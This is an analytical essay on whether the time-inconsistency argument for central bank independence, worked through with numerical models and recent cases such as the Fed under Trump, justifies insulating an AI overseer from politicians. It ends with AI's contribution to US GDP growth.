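# Does the time-inconsistency case for central bank independence apply to AI oversight?

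## Why governments are tempted to break promises about inflation

A central bank is the public body that controls a country's money supply and its basic interest rate. In most advanced economies, politicians give the bank a goal, usually low and stable inflation, and leave its officials to pursue it, with legal protection against interference. This arrangement is called central bank independence. It had become the norm in those economies by the turn of the millennium, according to *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (Schnabel, 2026), a speech by a board member of the European Central Bank (ECB).

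Much of the intellectual case for central bank independence came from one argument. A government that promises low inflation can gain something by breaking the promise after people have believed it. People can work this out, so they don't believe the promise, and the country ends up with high inflation and none of the gain. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that is best when announced stops being best once others have acted on it, so the planner is tempted to break it. The definition isn't specific to money, so the argument could also be a reason to protect an AI overseer from politicians. An AI overseer here is a public or publicly supervised body with power to set, check or enforce safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Whether the argument applies depends on what it assumes, and people who invoke it often confuse it with other complaints about politicians.

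### How surprise inflation creates jobs

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise over a year. Expected inflation, the rate people think is coming, matters because employers and workers agree on wages in advance. A union that expects prices to rise by 3% will ask for 3% more pay just to keep up with prices. Expected inflation can differ from what the authorities promise. Schnabel reports that in March 2026 the median consumer in the euro area expected inflation of 3% three years ahead, although the ECB aims for 2%.

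When inflation turns out higher than people expected, employment rises for a while. Milton Friedman gave the classic account in an address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. If the central bank puts more money into the economy when everyone expects stable prices, spending rises. Firms can sell more and charge more, while wages stay where last year's contracts set them. Labour is now cheap relative to what it produces, so firms hire. Workers take the jobs because the pay looks good at the prices they remember. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for raises to match, and unemployment drifts back to where it started. Friedman concluded that a rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, but a high rate will not. His personal guess was that the initial effect lasts two to five years before it begins to reverse.

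His example from Brazil shows the same mechanism in reverse. When Brazil cut inflation from more than 75% a year to about 45%, unemployment at first rose sharply because wages kept rising at a pace that suited the old rate. Although 45% is still very high inflation, it hurt employment because it was lower than people had expected when they agreed on wages.

Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, judge that half a century of evidence from many countries supports Friedman's claim that monetary policy cannot permanently raise employment. They are more critical of the Phillips curve, the short-run relation between inflation and unemployment that Friedman used to frame his point. The temporary gain in employment is therefore real enough to tempt policymakers, but the textbook curve is not a reliable guide to its exact size.

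### One promise, worked through in numbers

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that choosing the best policy at each date, given the current situation, can fail even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows what every policy will do. Many economists before the late 1970s had wanted to run the economy this way, as an engineering problem. But unlike a rocket's path, wages and investment depend on what people expect the government to do.

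Their general proof needs only two periods. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that could fix its second-period policy at the outset would consider both the policy's direct effect and its earlier effect on people who anticipate it. A government that waits until the second period to choose considers only the direct effect, because it can no longer change what happened in the first. It therefore chooses a different policy, unless early decisions don't depend on later policy or make no difference to the social goal. People who understand this expect the different policy from the start. Discretion means choosing whatever looks best at each moment, unbound by earlier announcements. The alternative is commitment, an arrangement that prevents the government from departing from what it announced or heavily penalizes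 it for doing so.

Inflation was their main example, and it fits in a few lines of algebra. Suppose society's loss in a given year is

L = π² + λ(y − k)², with y = π − πᵉ.

Here π is inflation in per cent, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Output, y, is how far production (and with it employment) is above its normal level, and only surprise inflation changes it. The target k is how far above normal society would like output to be, and λ is the weight society puts on missing that target relative to the weight it puts on inflation. The example uses illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and k = 4.

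Barro and Gordon (1983), building on Kydland and Prescott's example, explain in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* why society might want more output than normal. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so people left to themselves produce less than would be good for society as a whole. A government cannot remove these distortions entirely because it needs revenue. If society did not want more output than normal (k = 0), the government would gain nothing from surprise inflation and the problem would disappear.

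If a government promises zero inflation, the public believes it, and the government keeps the promise, then inflation and expected inflation are both zero and output stays at its normal level. The loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8, all of it from output falling short of the target.

The government can reconsider after employers and workers have signed contracts that assume zero inflation. Expected inflation, πᵉ, is then fixed at 0, so the loss is π² + 0.5(π − 4)². A little inflation adds almost nothing to the first term, because the square of a small number is tiny, while the extra output reduces the second term by much more. The loss is smallest at π = 1.33, where output is 1.33% above normal. The loss there is 5.33, compared with 8 at zero inflation, so society as a whole is better off than if the government had kept its promise.

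But the public can make the same calculation. If people expect inflation of 1.33, the government's best choice becomes 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it becomes 1.93. In general, the best choice is π = (4 + πᵉ)/3. Expected and chosen inflation stop rising at 2, the only rate where they are equal. Inflation then surprises no one, so output gains nothing, and the loss is 2² + 8 = 12.

| What happens | People expect | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
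|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Promise believed and broken | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Promise not believed, government does what then looks best | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Promise not believed, government keeps it anyway | 2 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

The last row shows why the government can't simply deliver zero inflation. Once people expect inflation of 2 and have built it into wages, zero inflation makes labour expensive and pushes output 2% below normal, much as in Brazil. Given those expectations, inflation of 2 is the best available policy. Barro and Gordon compare advising such a government to keep prices stable with telling a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

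The extra two points are the inflation bias, the inflation that results when a government cannot commit and the public knows it. In this model the bias equals λ × k, so a government that cared twice as much about output (λ = 1) would end up with inflation of 4 and no extra jobs. That result also led to a remedy proposed in 1985, appointing an official who dislikes inflation more than society does.

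Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) gives an even simpler version, in which the government's loss is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where a measures the harm from inflation and b the gain from each point of surprise. The government's best choice of inflation is b/a whatever people expect. The loss is −b²/2a (a net gain) if it breaks a believed promise, 0 if it keeps the promise, and b²/2a under discretion. This is the same ranking as in the example above, where the losses were 5.33, 8 and 12. Barro and Gordon call the gap between keeping and breaking a believed promise the "temptation", which is 2.67 in that example.

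In their version, the argument also doesn't require surprise inflation to raise employment. The term b can stand for any benefit from surprise inflation, including extra government revenue, so someone who doubts the Phillips curve can still accept the argument.

### A well-meaning and far-sighted government

The government in this model has the same loss function as society. Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers should lose their discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". They write that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the whole future effect of each decision into account. It occurs because no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how their policy, through expectations, affects what people do today.

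The result was surprising because, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the bad outcome arises among identical households under a perfectly benevolent government. Bad policy is easier to explain when the ruler is greedy or the society is divided. Stokey adds a qualification that shorter accounts often omit, which is that the households have matching interests but don't act as a team. They would all gain if they could agree to be fooled about inflation, but each wants its own wage to keep up with prices, and none will accept a lower wage so that the whole country can enjoy more output.

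It is harder to tell whether real governments have behaved this way. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of their Nobel-winning work, credits the theory with explaining why many countries stayed trapped in high inflation in the 1970s while their governments kept announcing that it would fall. Stokey, however, suggests that the inflation of the 1970s may have been a case of well-intentioned but misguided policy, and that incompetence and interest-group pressure lie behind many of the biggest blunders. The model shows that good intentions are not enough to keep inflation low, but it does not show that the problem it describes caused the inflation of the 1970s.

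Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that the public could check, not an independent central bank. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay. Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, a speech by the president of Germany's Bundesbank, notes that neither their paper nor Barro and Gordon's on reputation was written specifically with independence in mind. The argument that governments should commit by giving the decision to someone else came later and needs its own defence.

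### Three arguments often confused with this one

Short-termism means giving too little weight to later costs. A government that skips bridge repairs to save money this year is short-termist, and it would do the same damage if nobody formed expectations about bridges. Time inconsistency is a different fault. The numerical example covers a single year, so the government has no later costs to neglect, yet the loss still rises from 8 to 12. Stokey treats protection against myopic or greedy officials as a separate reason for rules, one she thinks economists should revive. Popular accounts are less careful about the distinction. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, an otherwise clear primer, describes "a monetary policymaker with a short horizon" who eases policy to get a boom, and presents a longer horizon as one cure.

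Patience can help, but only indirectly, through reputation. In their paper on reputation, Barro and Gordon assume that a government that breaks its word loses the public's trust for one period and then regains it. With the numbers used here, breaking the promise gains the government 2.67 this year but raises next year's loss from 8 to 12. A government that values next year's losses at more than two-thirds of this year's would therefore keep its word without being legally bound to. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain and the later penalty are the same size, so any discounting of the future rules out zero inflation, and reputation can sustain only an outcome between the ideal rule and full discretion. Patience thus helps a government that deals repeatedly with the same public and whose conduct the public can see. An impatient government is both short-sighted and tempted to break its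 promises, and each problem makes the other harder to fix.

Pre-election booms are a separate problem, because a politician who wants lower interest rates before a vote, with the inflation to follow afterwards, has different aims from the public. This remains a concern. President Trump's main demand of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was for rate cuts, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Trump Wants the Fed to Rescue Him Ahead of the Midterms*. A week before the November 2026 elections, the Fed's rate-setting committee was preparing to meet with another increase among its options, according to National Journal's *With Election Day a week out, will the Fed act* (2026). The risk of pre-election booms is a good reason to keep candidates from controlling interest rates, but the model does not depend on elections, since a benevolent ruler appointed for life would face the same table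 of losses.

In practice, the time-inconsistency argument and the argument from electoral incentives are often combined. According to *Challenges to independence*, a lecture published by Brookings, extensive evidence shows that under political control "electoral incentives make it difficult to sustain a credible commitment to price stability". Of the two ideas in that sentence, only credibility is part of Kydland and Prescott's argument. Evidence that politicians inflate before elections supports independence, but it doesn't establish whether the time-inconsistency model is right.

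Governments also print money to pay for things. Friedman thought most major inflations had come from war, which forced governments to create money on top of what they raised in taxes. The fear today is of fiscal dominance, in which public debt grows so large that the central bank can no longer raise interest rates without endangering the government's finances. In *Two words that worry global central bankers the most*, Irwin (2026) reported in August that central bankers feared such an era was starting. Schnabel cites International Monetary Fund projections that US government debt will rise from 124% of national income in 2025 to 142% in 2031.

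A government's revenue motive for inflation is less distinct from the motive of Kydland and Prescott's public-spirited policymaker than Buol and Vaughan (2003) suggest in *Rules vs. Discretion*. Barro and Gordon observe that the US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of *unexpected* inflation would have cut the real value of the debt by about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion the government earned that year from creating money. Lenders who foresee this will demand higher interest, so the same time-inconsistency problem arises. A government that openly prints money because it cannot collect taxes has a different problem. It lacks revenue, but it deceives nobody and breaks no promise.

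### Flood plains and patents

Kydland and Prescott introduced their idea with two cases that have nothing to do with money, because they thought it was obvious in those cases and wanted readers to see that it applied to inflation too.

In the first example, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a particular flood plain, but once houses are there, it makes sense to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government can announce that it will build no defences, but prospective owners expect it to protect them once enough people have moved in. They therefore move in, and the army's engineers build the levees. Buol and Vaughan retell the story with disaster relief in place of levees. Officials swear that flood victims will get no help, but after a flood is shown on television, the government pays them. By then, helping them is both humane and correct. A law against building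 on the plain would have avoided the problem, because it acts on the owners before they have changed the government's options.

In the patent example, an inventor spends years and a fortune on a new product because the state promises a temporary monopoly on selling it. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only keeps prices high, so the best policy from then on is to let everyone copy it. Inventors who expected this would not bother. The damage is that products never get made, which is much harder to see than houses built behind a levee.

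Kydland and Prescott remark that few people seriously propose cancelling patents once the inventions exist. People usually debate how long patents should last, which is a question about the rule. Kydland and Prescott took this as a model for thinking about other policies. The patent example also shows that governments can face the temptation for a very long time without giving in to it wholesale.

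They saw the same danger in the energy policy of their own day. They agreed with supporters of taxing away oil companies' "excessive" profits that the tax could not affect investments already made, but argued that companies that expected such taxes would invest less in new oil. Economists call it hold-up when someone changes the terms against an investor after the money has been spent and cannot be recovered. The Royal Swedish Academy gives an extreme example. If a government cannot commit to future tax rates, then once people have saved, it can tax the income from their savings at 100% without discouraging that saving, which has already happened. Everyone foresees the tax, so nobody saves, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

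### A four-part test

Stokey names two ingredients that a situation of this kind needs. Expectations about future policy must shape what private people do now, and what they do must have effects on others that they don't take into account. If one adds the promise and the resulting loss, her ingredients turn into a test that works for any subject:

1. Someone makes a promise about what they will do later.
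2. Others act now, on their expectation of whether the promiser will keep it.
3. Their action changes what is best for the promiser.
4. Because people foresee this, everyone ends up worse off than if the promise had been binding.

Inflation meets the test for time inconsistency. The government promises zero inflation, and workers and employers set wages according to the inflation they expect. Once the contracts are signed, the government is tempted to choose a different rate, and the loss rises from 8 to 12. Patents would also meet the test in a country with no firm patent law.

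Part 3 is the part most likely to fail, and the rival arguments do not satisfy it. An approaching election changes what a politician wants, whether or not the public has relied on a promise. A short-sighted government undervalues the future from the start, so it can choose badly even if nothing changes. A wartime treasury prints money because the war is expensive. Each of these problems can justify taking a decision away from politicians, but a binding promise is not the natural remedy for any of them.

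Part 4 also needs care, because the models treat every household as identical, so a loss for one is a loss for all. In the flood plain example, though, a family living behind a levee that other people's taxes paid for may be quite content with the outcome. Parties that profit from a promise nobody believes have no reason to want it made binding, and may work to keep it weak.

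## The conservative central banker, and how well independence has worked

Kydland and Prescott wanted laws that would bind the government in advance. Rogoff (1985) instead argued, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, that society can make itself better off by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on inflation and leaving that person free to choose policy. Such a person is a conservative delegate, an official who is given a decision because they weigh one harm more heavily than society does. "Conservative" refers only to that weight, not to political party.

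The delegate makes no promise and follows no rule, so they still have discretion. Appointing them works by lowering the inflation the public expects. In the earlier example, people expected inflation of 2 from a government with λ = 0.5. If they know that the delegate has a λ of 0.25, they expect 1, since the bias equals λ × k. The public doesn't have to trust a promise, as long as it knows the delegate's preferences.

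### Why the ideal official still cares about jobs

In an economy without shocks, the best delegate would be an official who cares only about inflation, with a λ of zero. That official would deliver zero inflation, everyone would expect it, and the loss would be 8, the same as with a promise that is believed and kept. Rogoff showed that this official is no longer the best choice when the economy is subject to shocks.

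A supply shock is an event, such as a jump in the price of oil, that changes how much the economy produces at a given rate of inflation. With shocks, the output equation becomes y = π − πᵉ + ε, where ε is the shock. It averages zero and has a variance of 9, so a typical shock moves output by about 3 percentage points. Employers and workers agree on wages first, then the shock arrives, and the official sees it before choosing inflation. An official whose own weight on output is m will choose

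π = mk − [m/(1 + m)]ε.

The first term is the inflation bias. The second is the help that the official gives in a bad year, when ε is negative and a little extra inflation saves some output. A lower m shrinks both terms, and that is the whole difficulty. Society still judges the results by its own λ of 0.5, so its expected loss is

m²k² + 9(m² + λ)/(1 + m)² + λk².

| Official's weight on output | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −3 | Output after that shock | Society's expected loss |
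|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 12.24 |
| 0.14 (the best available) | 0.56 | 0.93 | −2.63 | 11.91 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 0 | −3 | 12.5 |

An official who puts the same weight on inflation as society does will divide the harm from a bad shock between inflation and lost output exactly as society would like. A slightly stricter official gets this division slightly wrong, but small departures from the best division do almost no harm. The stricter official also lowers average inflation immediately, and a cut from 2 is a large benefit. Some extra strictness is therefore always better than none.

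At the other extreme, an official who ignores output delivers average inflation of zero, and letting it rise a little does almost no harm. But giving output even a little help in a bad year is valuable, because output is taking the entire shock. So caring only about inflation is always too strict. The ideal weight on inflation is, in Rogoff's words, "large, but finite". In the example, the best official puts roughly seven times as much weight on inflation as on output, while society puts twice as much.

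The size of the shocks determines how strict the delegate should be. If their variance were above 24 instead of 9, delegating to the official who cares only about inflation would be worse than not delegating. Whether the remedy would work in another field depends partly on how often society would want the delegate to be less strict.

### Contracts and targets

In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed keeping an official with ordinary preferences and tying their pay to inflation. In the example, the official would lose 4 (in the same units as society's loss) for each point of inflation. This cancels the temptation to inflate, because when everyone expects zero inflation, a first small rise reduces the loss from low output at a rate of 4 per point. The penalty is the same in good years and bad, so the official still responds to shocks as society would wish. Average inflation falls to zero and the expected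 loss falls to 11, which matches the best binding rule and is lower than under any official in the table. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, identifies New Zealand as the country that put this idea into practice, with penalties that can include the governor's dismissal.

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that an inflation target can achieve the same result. The government tells an official with society's λ to aim for the best inflation rate minus the expected bias, which here gives a target of −2. The official overshoots by 2 on average, so inflation averages zero and the loss is again 11. Svensson admitted that such targets "may on average be exceeded" and may not be fully credible, but thought them much easier to implement than contracts. His result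 weakens when unemployment persists from one year to the next. A fixed target then removes the average bias but not the part that varies with conditions, and the best arrangement combines a varying target with a conservative official.

Few central banks match any of these designs closely. González-Páramo thinks the German Bundesbank before 1998 is the one clear case of Rogoff's conservative banker. Most countries combined a legal mandate for stable prices with protection from political instructions and a duty to explain decisions in public.

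### Can the government just fire the official?

Bennett McCallum raised the main objection in 1995. He argued that Walsh's contract only relocates the temptation to break a promise, because the government has to enforce the penalty. Once people have set wages expecting zero inflation, the government would like the official to inflate, so it has an incentive to waive the penalty. In the example, the government would gain 2.67 by cancelling the contract, the same amount it would gain by breaking its own promise if there were no central banker. González-Páramo accepts that the contract works only if the government can credibly honour it.

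The objection applies equally to Rogoff's official, whom a government can dismiss. Suppose the government could do so after wages are set and then choose the inflation rate itself. Removing an official whose weight on output is 0.25 would gain it 0.67 in a calm year and 1.71 after a shock of −3. Removing one who cares only about inflation would gain it 2.67 and 8.17 respectively. The government therefore has the most to gain from removing the strictest officials, especially in a crisis. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) recall in *A Fresh Look at Central Bank Independence* that Friedman noticed something similar in 1962. He doubted that any country had ever had a fully independent central bank, because the banks had used their independence only while they had no serious conflict with the rest of the government.

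Defenders of delegation reply that dismissing a central banker is slow, visible and politically damaging. The slowness and visibility matter more than they may seem to. A government that controls interest rates directly can surprise the public in an afternoon. If it must first change a law or win a court case, workers, employers and lenders have months to anticipate higher inflation and build it into wages and interest rates. By the time the official is gone, the government has nothing to gain from looser policy, because the gain depended entirely on surprise.

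In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. If the penalty in the example were 1, an official with a weight of 0.25 would be safe from being overruled in calm years, when the government would gain 0.67 by doing so, but at risk after a shock of −3, when it would gain 1.71. Lohmann's official knows this and gives way after extreme shocks, just far enough to avoid being overruled. Society may prefer this arrangement, since a strict official does the most harm after extreme shocks.

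McCallum is right that delegation relocates the temptation. But a government may find it much harder to override a governor's legal protection than to break a promise about next year's inflation, so relocating the temptation can matter. How hard it is to remove a governor depends on the country and can't be settled in a model.

### What the cross-country evidence supports

In the best-known test, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged roughly 8%. Alesina and Summers found no relationship between independence and the average level or variability of growth or unemployment.

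The finding about variability is awkward for Rogoff's argument, although advocates usually present it as good news. His conservative banker lowers inflation but makes output less stable. If independent banks lowered inflation without making output less stable, then either they were not Rogoff's kind of banker or the benefit had another source, such as preventing candidates for office from controlling interest rates. Later studies that González-Páramo surveys found less stable output in some cases, but no significant connection with the degree of independence.

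Other researchers widened the sample. Wachtel and Blejer credit much of the idea's influence to a 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, which covered 72 countries over the postwar period. A 1978 attempt had covered only 12 and attracted little notice. Researchers score a central bank by reading its statute and awarding points. Davide Romelli's recent index, which has 42 components, gives a score of 1 if the bank's own council appoints the governor and 0 if the finance minister does. It also gives 1 for a governor's term of eight years or more and 0 for a term under four years.

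The law may not show how independent a central bank is in practice, so some researchers count how often governors leave office. González-Páramo reports that inflation is higher where governors change more often, at any level of legal independence. That fits the theory, but causation could also run the other way, since governors can lose their jobs after a burst of inflation.

Wachtel and Blejer, who support independence, call the evidence "rather shaky". The weights in the indexes of independence are arbitrary, and the relationship between independence and low inflation is weaker in emerging economies than in rich ones. A strong financial industry that dislikes inflation could also produce both an independent bank and stable prices. Timing is a more serious problem. They cite work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that found many instances in which countries reformed their central banks after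 inflation had begun to fall, so the reforms could not have started those declines. Romelli's study of 154 central banks since 1972 raises a related problem, which is that governments generally strengthen independence after periods of high inflation, when some fall is likely anyway.

González-Páramo is more confident. He reads the newer and statistically more careful studies as showing that independence significantly lowers inflation in rich and poor countries, and even in autocracies, though by less in the low-inflation years of the late 2010s. Independence probably helps, but how much is far less certain, and no cross-country correlation can show whether it helps by solving the time-inconsistency problem or by keeping out politicians who want a boom or cheap credit.

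### Pressure without dismissal

Governments rarely need to fire central bankers to influence them. Carola Binder used quarterly country reports from two analysis firms to record political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In more than 90% of cases, according to González-Páramo, politicians wanted lower interest rates or a delay in publishing statistics. Banks with strong legal protection came under pressure as often as the others. Inflation rose after the pressure even where the bank resisted, though it rose more where the bank gave in.

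That last result complicates the defenders' reply. If people see a president attacking the central bank, they may expect more inflation before anything has happened to the bank, and that expectation is itself harmful. A dismissal is hard to exploit because the public can see it, but this visibility also means that a threat alone can do harm.

Turkey shows how easily a government can remove central bank governors. The law gave its governors five-year terms until 2019. President Erdoğan took the power to appoint them by decree in July 2018. He dismissed one in July 2019, another in 2020 and a third in March 2021, the last two after they had raised interest rates. Annual inflation rose from almost 10% in September 2019 to 85% in October 2022. The pandemic and higher energy prices account for some of that rise, though they affected other countries too. In Britain, by contrast, Liz Truss proposed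 in 2022 to review the Bank of England's independence and had to back down within months.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The United States is a harder test, because its central bank has strong legal protection but the president is determined to get round it. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause". Kohn (2026), a former vice-chair of the Fed, said in May that threats to its independence had reached levels not seen since 1951, when the Fed freed itself from the Treasury's control. Earlier presidents had also pressed Fed chairs for easier money, as Lyndon Johnson did with William McChesney Martin and Richard Nixon did with Arthur Burns. Kohn thinks President Trump has gone further by attacking the norm that policy disagreement is no reason to dismiss a governor.

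In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies the accusation. She went to court and won an order that kept her in office.

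On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. The majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that "cause" must meet a "substantial threshold". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know this, and it would affect how they voted. He also quoted Alexander Hamilton's 1790 warning that mere "suspicion" of political control would damage a national bank's credit. Hamilton's concern was what lenders would expect, which is close to Kydland and Prescott's argument. On the same day, the Court struck down similar protection for other agencies, making the Fed an exception.

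The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook, if true, would be sufficient cause, and it left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported on 9 October that the White House had since created a committee of inquiry and wanted Cook to appear in early November. Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration later moved the hearing to 14 December, the date given in Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook's lawyers replied in November that she would not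 attend the hearing, which they said the White House had already decided.

The campaign against Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, instead involved a criminal investigation. In January it became public that the Justice Department was investigating his testimony to Congress about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. Powell called the investigation part of an effort to pressure the Fed over interest rates. The department closed the case in April. In September the Fed's inspector general found no crime or administrative misconduct, but criticised the management of the project, whose costs had more than doubled to $2.5 billion (Brown 2026, *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe*). The attorney general then ruled out reopening the case (Brown 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). Unusually for a former chair, Powell has stayed on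 as an ordinary governor, with a term that runs to January 2028. Trump had threatened to fire him if he stayed, and in the autumn again called on him to resign.

So removal has been slow and highly visible. More than a year after Trump announced Cook's dismissal, she was still a governor. The pressure had also not clearly produced the rate cuts he wanted before the November elections.

It is less clear that the attempt has hurt the president much. Kohn calls the response from Congress limited and "troubling", because many Republicans have been reluctant to challenge Trump. The officials, meanwhile, have faced investigations and lawsuits. Legal protection against dismissal also doesn't apply when a term expires. Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chair in the ordinary way, and a president who waits for terms to end can replace a good part of the board without firing anyone. By staying on the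 board, Powell has at least denied Trump one more seat to fill.

### Carrying the argument beyond money

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to state when any public body should have insulation, meaning that law and practice protect its officials from pressure, for example through fixed terms and limits on dismissal. Tucker (2018), *Unelected Power*, a set of lecture slides on his book of that name, describes expertise, the usual justification, as "necessary but not sufficient". A government that lacks knowledge can create an independent body to advise it in public and still make the decision itself. Advice cannot give the government credibility, so in Tucker's view the case for insulation has to rest on a need for credible commitment.

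That criterion alone would cover far too many policy areas, since, as Tucker says, most of government has trouble making credible promises. He therefore also requires that the public has broadly settled what it wants, and that the official does not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about basic values. Monetary policy roughly meets these conditions, but taxation and social security do not. Tucker also contrasts environmental policy with financial stability on whether the public's preferences are settled.

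The legislature must also set an objective that outsiders can monitor. Tucker writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that "committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all." A 2% inflation target easily meets this requirement. His examples of vagueness include the US Environmental Protection Agency's duty to protect health with an "adequate margin of safety," and a safety mandate for an AI overseer could easily be just as vague.

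Tucker also argues that the literature after Kydland and Prescott assumes someone will stick to the rule without explaining why. His explanation is that an official who wants esteem from colleagues and the public for delivering the mandate, more than popularity or the next job, has a reason to stick to the rule that a politician facing an election lacks. This can work only where a profession or the public can tell whether the official has succeeded, and honours success. A vague mandate therefore weakens the official's motive as well as the public's ability to check performance.

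One of his arguments for independent central banks is that keeping the power to print money away from the executive protects the separation of powers, since a president who had it could raise revenue without asking the legislature for taxes. This argument does not extend to most other regulators, because few of them have anything like a power to tax.

Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the time-inconsistency case had lost its force even for monetary policy, because the main problem had become too little inflation. Tucker answered that the commitment problem was wider than a bias towards inflation. He said politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, because savers disliked it and investors would not have trusted politicians to end it. The inflation of 2021 to 2023 has since undercut Summers's premise. His reasoning still holds, though, because an argument for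 insulation that rests on a temptation is only as strong as the evidence that the temptation still exists.

Political scientists had already applied the credibility argument to ordinary regulators. Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that European governments gave power to independent agencies because elected politicians could not make believable long-term promises. Any majority can undo what the last one did, and ministers think about the next election. His account mixes time inconsistency with short-termism and changes of government, though an independent agency might ease all three.

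Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea by scoring the legal independence of regulators across Western Europe, much as economists had scored central banks. He found that regulators of utilities such as telecoms and electricity were more independent than those in fields such as food safety and the environment. This pattern fits the hold-up problem, in which the owner of a power network fears that a government will later force its prices down. An independent regulator reassures the owner. Governments evidently saw less need to reassure anyone about food safety. This may weaken the analogy with AI, because an AI overseer would be more like a safety regulator than a telecoms regulator. Gilardi also found that governments at greater risk of losing office tended to create more independent agencies, which suggests that some wanted to constrain their successors more than themselves.

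The closest parallel to the monetary argument is about carbon prices, and Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash set it out in 2003. A government announces that emitting carbon will be expensive for decades, hoping that companies will build low-carbon power stations. Once the stations are built, the government would like to cut the carbon price, because voters dislike high energy bills and the companies can't undo their investment. Companies foresee this and build too little. This case meets all four parts of the earlier test. Helm and his colleagues proposed an independent agency modeled on a central bank.

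Governments have mostly declined to delegate climate policy to independent authorities. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an expert committee that recommends limits on emissions and reports publicly on progress, but ministers propose the limits and Parliament approves them. Tucker thinks expertise can justify this kind of advisory role. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later, after winning an election in which it had promised to do so. Companies that had invested because of the carbon price lost out, but an independent authority could not have kept the price in place without overruling what voters had just chosen.

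## What elected officials gain and lose by going easy on AI

Surprise inflation tempts a government because the extra jobs come first and the harm comes later. Going easy on AI developers may offer a similar trade. Investment and growth appear within months, while the harms an overseer would guard against are uncertain and may not occur until a later government is in office. A politician who accepts this trade is being short-termist rather than time-inconsistent, because the trade doesn't involve a promise. Short-termism could still justify taking decisions about AI away from politicians, and it makes their promises harder to keep.

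The trade is tempting only if the growth is real and voters reward it. Both are less certain than they look.

### How much growth AI brings

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and later revised it to 4.3%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the revision to the AI build-out, software and consumer spending. In its summary of the first estimate, the bureau credits investment, consumer spending and government spending. It doesn't mention AI, which has no separate line in the bureau's national accounts.

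Any figure for AI's share of growth is therefore an estimate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's top AI adviser until March 2026, put it at 75% in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, gives figures that support this. Spending on computing equipment, software and research added 1.52 percentage points to growth, which the bureau then put at 2%. But the calculation ignores imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys an imported chip, the purchase counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import.

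Three Federal Reserve economists corrected for this in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). They estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, or roughly a third of it, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the last quarter of 2025, the correction cut AI's contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14. These figures are also rough, because the categories include ordinary office computers and leave out the networking equipment in data centres.

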